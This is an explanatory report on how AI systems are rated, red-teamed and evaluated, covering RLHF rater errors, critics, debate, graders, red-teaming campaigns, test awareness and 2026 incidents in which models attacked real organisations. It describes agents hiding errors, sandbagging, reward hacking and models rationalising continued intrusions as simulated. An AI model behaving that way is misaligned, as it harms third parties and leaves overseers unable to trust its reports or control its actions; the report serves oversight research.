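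The reply is only partly convincing, since a rater with three minutes and the full text can check at least a quotation or two, which the reward model could not. The reading results show what can happen when nothing in the reward depends on the truth, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The programming result is better evidence. Its reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), so the model was trained on something close to a hurried human's judgment. In both tasks, the raters did make mistakes, whatever had made the answers persuasive.

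Other evidence points the same way. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction along with the frequency of weasel words and unverified claims.

A rater's general impression of an answer can matter as much as its argument. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone hides factual errors. They also included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being off topic didn't change whether the facts in these answers were true, and the raters had instructions to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked more factual errors in these answers. The poor impression may have led them to see errors that weren't there, and a good impression probably leads raters to overlook real errors.

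### Raters who see only part of the work

Giving raters more time doesn't help if they can't see the evidence. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands or browsing the web, do much of their work out of raters' sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. In its main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed or that the agent never tried it.

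To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user carries on as if the software were there. Doing nothing is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A trusting rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, so the rater values an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

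| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Try, and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, so it teaches the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because once they put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%, an empty log looks worse to them than a visible error.

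The general result follows from simple bookkeeping. Write J for the true average value of a behaviour and J_obs for its average value in the rater's eyes. The gap between them is

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

Leaving ties aside, the behaviour that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the behaviour that is best, so the gap between the two is larger. The rater must therefore be overestimating it more, underestimating it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, which means that the agent wastes effort on proving how well it has worked. For example, if a rater tends to assume that a step the agent doesn't mention was skipped, the agent learns to print pages of details that the rater would rather not read.

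The proof assumes unlimited data and a rater who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so real raters could do worse. The result also depends on the rater not knowing the agent's habits. A perfectly rational rater who knew that this agent always hid its errors would give an empty log its true value of −5, and hiding them would bring no reward.

Developers could try to design training to account for what the rater can't see. In four toy experiments, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that made this adjustment found it in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify it. When two outcomes leave identical logs, the choices show only what the rater thinks of them on average, and more comparisons can't separate them. The rater then needs to see more of the work or get help from something that can.

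### AI-written critiques

One way to help raters is to have a second model read the answer and list its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to criticise code.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI needed code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. They also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they had something definite to look for. They agreed with each other less when they rated critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse.

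CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who compared critiques preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that models had made on their own.

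When a person works with CriticGPT, they start from its list of comments and choose which to keep, change or delete. Contractors deleted comments fairly often but seldom added any. The combined critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but still more than people's. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, overall, a reviewer with CriticGPT outperformed one without it 60% of the time. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was starting to build such critics into its rating work.

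The main new error that AI assistance adds is the invented bug. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Suppose that ten of 100 programs have a serious bug, and that the critic correctly flags eight of them but wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound programs. 18 of its 26 warnings are then false. A rater who trusts every warning fails 18 good programs, and one who is tired of false warnings may approve the eight bad programs that the critic caught.

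McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. The critiques could also have misled reviewers into lowering some ratings.

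Reviewers who are given the same advice can seem to agree more than they really do. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people reviewed a conference submission using the same AI critique and scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are weak evidence that the critique narrowed the spread, but if it did, a developer who measured only agreement would have taken the change for an improvement.

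McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings writes better code, which would have been the most important test. They warn that critic models may add their own consistent biases to the labels.

### When help removes the useful corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger study, found that AI help can make people repeat the AI's mistakes. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, with questions such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted. The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which models still make many mistakes.

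People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. They often made mistakes on different items, so someone who always picked whichever of the two was right would have reached 78.0%.

In one form of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The order was random and the raters couldn't see which answer the AI favoured. Converting the study's percentages into counts per 1,000 items gives this picture:

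| Per 1,000 items | People right without help | People right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| AI wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

A developer already has the AI's answers, so people add only their corrections. They made 127 corrections without the suggestions and only 71 with them. The total hardly changes, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would have found the suggestions more or less harmless.

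In the second form of help, Google's Gemini split each task into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people still corrected fewer of the AI's errors (21.8%, down from 36.2%). Gemini had left them little to do, filling in 96% of the steps in one dataset on cultural knowledge. People also recognised fewer dangerous agent plans with either form of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than on their own (89.7%).

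Offering raters alternative suggestions didn't solve the problem. When the AI's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about emotional conversations. Wrong answers that a model ranks first apparently tend to convince people.

Shi and colleagues didn't assign the conditions in a way that proves cause and effect, and some comparisons are uneven. Suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, but the assistant couldn't search the web for these, while the AI that produced the comparison answers could. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

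The corrections people do make are also hard to use, because someone has to know when to believe the person rather than the AI. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI in each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than always relying on the better of the two. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They also cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which raters relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence but not its verdict.

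### Debate between models

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and the rater decides which is right. Researchers hope that raters can spot the better argument more easily than they can work out the answer alone. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known points of science and technology in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged one debate, choosing between two statements before and after reading it. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

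Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The percentages fit groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence, but more than four in ten judges still chose the false statement after the debate. When several people read a debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

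An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

Consultancy is a somewhat unfair baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that experimenters typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. Many of the judges' errors then occur because the consultant hides the relevant evidence. A chatbot that is usually right would be a better adviser. In the studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate has a mixed record compared with judges who answer alone. It helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but often didn't when everyone had the same information.

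Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is cheaper but unreliable. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method, including debate, failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

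A judge in a debate can still side with the more persuasive debater when that debater is wrong. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. The experiments are also set up so that one of the two statements is true, which isn't guaranteed in real life. If both debaters defend wrong answers, the judge can only pick the more convincing one.

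### Rubrics

A rubric replaces an overall verdict with a list of written criteria. People choose the criteria and their weights, and then a person or a model scores each answer against them. The total score can serve as a reward in training.

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A doctor might write a scoring list that gives five points for a warning about bleeding, three for advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and two for clear language. A reassuring answer without the warning gets at most five out of ten. But an answer that meets all three criteria and cites an invented study gets full marks, because no criterion covers invented evidence. Training on these scores would reward the model for meeting the criteria and would not penalize the invented study.

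Specific criteria can make raters more consistent. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists used a common rubric to judge 280 pieces of AI-assisted research on feasibility, soundness of method and consistency. Their average kappa was 0.67, which is respectable for expert judgement. The psychiatrists who rated mental health answers also had a detailed rubric but agreed far less, so a rubric alone doesn't produce agreement. A rubric probably helps most when it names a fact that the rater can look for, like the known bugs in CriticGPT's training. When criteria are vaguer, raters' general impressions can affect their marks. This happened with factual accuracy in Hosking and colleagues' study, even though the raters had a list of separate errors to mark.

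### AI graders

An AI grader marks the answers itself, so people no longer read most of them. People still write the instructions, choose a sample to check and decide how much disagreement to accept.

AI raters' agreement with people can look impressive. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same yes-or-no label 94% of the time, and their combined label matched human annotators on 92% of the examples checked. AI can also do better than people on questions with known answers. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that took on the profiles of particular people were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

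A figure such as 92% means little if bad answers are rare. The developer has to know the grader's false positive rate, and a random sample contains few of the dangerous answers needed to estimate it. If 5% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten. The expert needs up to 96 dangerous answers to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, and would have to read about 1,900 randomly chosen answers to find that many. Collecting dangerous answers deliberately and testing the grader on those takes much less work.

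Adding a second model as a grader helps less than adding a person. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, but only 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. The expert's labels can also be doubted, as the psychiatrists' disagreements showed.

People who supervise an AI grader also tend to redo its work instead of checking it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked workshop participants to oversee an AI that marked students' tests. Most began marking all the tests themselves, then realised that they would never finish. They decided to concentrate on tests where they expected the AI to be weakest, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full marks, and on students to whom it had given a failing mark. Checking selected tests like these finds more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but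 it can't show how often the grader is wrong overall, so a developer needs both kinds of check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can replace the human judge most completely in mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a chain of small steps, and a program checks that each one follows from the rules. An elegant or confident presentation does not affect the check. If the checker accepts the proof and the proof uses no extra assumptions, the formal statement is true, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

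Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A model might write in Lean that for every even number n greater than 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0. This is equivalent to the conjecture in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. For n = 10, p = q = 11 satisfies the equation, because 10 − 11 gives 0 and 0 − 11 gives 0. Any prime larger than n works the same way, and there is always a larger prime. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement a few lines long, but that proof would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

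This mistake resembles the one in the programming experiment, where passing two easy tests was treated as solving the problem. If a model is rewarded for any accepted proof and also writes the formal statements, training favours statements that are easy to prove. A mathematician can prevent this by writing the statement before the model starts, and can test it on small cases. For example, a mathematician who asked for the primes that add up to 10 and got 11 and 11 would see that the statement was wrong.

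This division of labour works because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can read every word of it, along with the definitions it relies on. Software can have formal specifications too, but they're harder to get right because they have to cover everything the user cares about. Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for a reply to someone who feels hopeless.

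## Adversarial testing by people before release

Developers can pay people to look for bad answers even if they can't specify what a bad answer looks like. These people, called red teamers, choose the questions and keep changing them until the model fails, whereas raters judge whatever answers the model gives. Red teaming works well for finding rare faults. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 touches on a certain topic, and that the model gives a dangerous answer in 10% of those conversations. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, but a red teamer who suspected the topic and tried it 30 times would have a 96% chance.

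### An early campaign

Anthropic was one of the first developers to describe a red-teaming campaign in detail. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 crowd workers in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly. Each worker wrote a plan and then talked with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies, which gave two chances to find a fault, and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these comparisons to train a reward model for harmlessness. At the end of the conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

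The workers made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful. Ordinary users would presumably get harmful answers far less often, because most of them aren't trying to. Success was partly a matter of opinion. Three other people reviewed 1,000 of the attempts, and their verdicts and the original worker's agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

RLHF made larger models harder to break, as measured by the reward model's scores. The most resistant version overall wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. But it was safe largely because it evaded questions. A red team that counts only harmful answers will give such an assistant a good score even if it is useless. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test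 of refusals, but someone with suicidal thoughts may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly, and some reused a template that asked for insults about one group after another. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff found that one model would write offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the workers' attempts. Some workers also asked for things they may not have been able to judge, such as instructions for making a drug, which only someone who knows chemistry could check.

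### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI recruits specialists to test its models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company had organised these campaigns since 2022. Staff first choose which harms to look for, and ask who might harm whom and how. For GPT-4 they prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they put more weight on misinformation and bias. These choices also determine whom the company recruits, since a chemist may know nothing about the politics of the region where a fake photograph would do the most damage.

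OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but later training may make the findings obsolete. Testing a nearly finished version shows which risks remain despite the safeguards, although that version may still lack the monitoring and account bans that apply after release. Only the released product has all these protections, and the public is already using it by then. The interface also matters because testers with programming access can send thousands of prompts, while those using the ordinary chat window see what a user would see.

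The testers save each conversation that went wrong, assign it to a category, rate its severity and explain the rating. OpenAI's staff compare these findings with the company's policies. Some findings fit no policy, so the staff must decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that its voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from the approved voices. Testers of an earlier DALL-E found a type of indirect request that got sexual images past the filters, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch.

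After fixing a problem, the developer has to test again. Repeating the whole campaign is expensive, so OpenAI uses the testers' prompts to build an automatic test. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like the ones that had caused trouble, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. The developer can run such a test on every new version. But if the developer has also trained the model on the same prompts, a good result may only mean that the model has learned those prompts. Holding some of the testers' findings back from training would help, and so would having the testers try again.

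Current testing campaigns combine people and automation. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind uses automated tests alongside specialist red teams, and that OpenAI uses them alongside expert reviews. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user, so that a conversation can develop differently each time. In one of its examples, the user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is preparing a romance scam. The model being tested fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. People, including psychologists and biologists, help design the situations and define a good response.

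### People and automated attackers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by users of Crucible, a practice site with 30 challenges involving language models. Automated attacks succeeded more often overall and did best on challenges that required systematic search. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creativity. Successful manual attacks were typically about five times as fast as automated ones.

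Only 5.2% of the users chose to automate their attacks. They may have been more skilled than the rest, so the study doesn't show how much automation itself helped. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes further difficulties with such comparisons. Public contests attract many beginners, who lower the average human success rate, although a developer should worry more about the best attackers. Counting attempts is also misleading, because a program may need far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner.

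Automated attackers can also be narrow. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), many of them search for a single type of weakness. A program that finds the same fault 1,000 times has a high success rate but has revealed only one fault. Programs also need a way to recognise success, and nobody had written a test for a chatbot imitating its user's voice before a person heard it happen.

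Attack methods devised by people and by programs seem to work best together. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an automated attacker with each kind and with both. The attacker succeeded in 75% of cases with methods people had devised and in 78% with methods it had devised itself. For the two combined, the paper gives 82% in one place and 86% in another. The automated attacker carried out all the attacks, so the experiment compares people's ideas with a program's.

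Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a similar division of labour. The company runs public contests in which people look for new attacks, then tests many models with attacks from those contests. In November 2026 it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Similar attempts tend to fail together, so an attacker who doesn't vary them much would need more. An automated attacker can easily make 50 attempts, though, so even a low success rate per attempt matters unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

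### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 1,000 independent attempts and find no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The clean result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The upper bound for n clean attempts is roughly 3/n, so the developer would need about three million clean attempts to lower it to one in a million.

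*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety tests as scientific experiments and asking what they measured and which claims the results support. The 0.3% bound depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the attempts are independent. If 50 testers each try 20 variations of one idea, and each tester's variations always succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only 50 attempts and the bound rises to about 6%. Another assumption is that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If reviewers miss half of the harmful answers at random, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

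The bound also applies to real use only if the attempts resemble it, and a red team's attempts don't. Most users are less hostile than red teamers, so the actual failure rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. As with checks on an AI grader, only a random sample can show how often the model fails. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

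### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which found that the company's models did this in some scenarios. They may also recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. The report raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. It could do so on a human's instructions or on its own, for instance because a poor score would make its release more likely.

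Suppose that the model recognised 900 of the 1,000 clean attempts in the example as tests. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that case is about 3%. If the model recognised every attempt, the developer has learned nothing about that behaviour. The developer also doesn't know how many attempts the model recognised, because the model need not mention this in its written reasoning.

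Researchers differ on how much testing can still show. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubts that results generalize far beyond the situations tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on internal transcripts, and it relies on monitoring after release as a separate source of evidence.

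### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident.

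All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because somebody had misconfigured the environment.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
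| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, in four separate runs | Recognised the company as real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised the target as real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

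Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view and said Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its run, without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. The researchers also restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

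The research model that stopped was probably lucky, since it usually continued when the researchers reran its decision.

Pre-release testing had not warned Anthropic of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during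 a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave it internet access.

People cannot review such tests by reading them. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time would need more than 700 years to read those at ten minutes each, and some of the attacks ran for over ten hours. Automatic review also has weaknesses. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour.

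### Outside evaluators

Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so preparing for an outside review can itself turn up problems. METR's investigation was planned to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

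The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that outsiders can also supply knowledge and staff that a developer lacks. OpenAI asks outsiders to run their own tests and review its methods, and has specialists try the model on tasks from their field. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally.

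Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's Astra model in five business days before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. They are in a weak position to ask for more time because, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes, testing depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but doesn't require it.

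OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire give evaluators more time. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 500 working days in total, and publish two reports. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice a model doing so. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

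The agreements still fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an evaluator about a problem that it didn't know to ask about, so these limits could hide exactly the faults that an outsider is supposed to find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

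OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, though people who already use the model would learn of it later.

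Money and personal ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products for free and shares a building with some of their staff. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, for its own programme. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluation groups share funders and people, citing a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose future giving depends heavily on two AI companies' stock market listings.

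None of this shows that any particular finding is wrong. A METR report in November 2026 on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation, an outcome that a captive evaluator would be unlikely to produce. Qualified people without such ties are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under, and a disclosure of this kind made SecureBio's four days public.

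## Training on the reactions of users

Raters and red teamers follow the developer's instructions, whereas users just want an answer and occasionally tap a thumbs-up or a heart under a reply they like. These reactions are free, and they come from people who know what they were asking for, which a paid rater often has to guess. For these reasons, Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, partly on users' hearts (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

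### From a heart to a reward

Users give a heart to about one reply in 1,000. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts correlated most strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week. When the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay, since people who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and stay longer.

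The training set contained 1 million replies, of which 100,000 had a heart. At the usual rate, it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many. The researchers raised the share of hearts to 10%, presumably because a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that no reply would ever get one. They then trained a small language model to read up to ten turns of a conversation and estimate the probability p that the latest reply would get a heart. The loss for each example was

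−ln p if the reply got a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

An estimate of 10% therefore cost 2.30 if the user did give a heart and only 0.11 if not.

A heart is harder to interpret than a preference comparison because the user has no second answer to the same message to compare it with. If grateful users give more hearts, the reward model may learn to recognise grateful users instead of good replies. To test how much this matters, the researchers took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences. This was a mild test, because a rater had compared the two answers before the researchers separated them.

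Given one reply with a heart and one without, the heart model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave their replies to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to score well on the heart model, so none of them had learned to exploit its mistakes.

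Han and colleagues combined the heart model with a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot trained on whichever of four answers the relevant reward model scored highest. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions of the chatbot, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

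Meta then compared the three versions in an A/B test, with at least 1 million prompts for each.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
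| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

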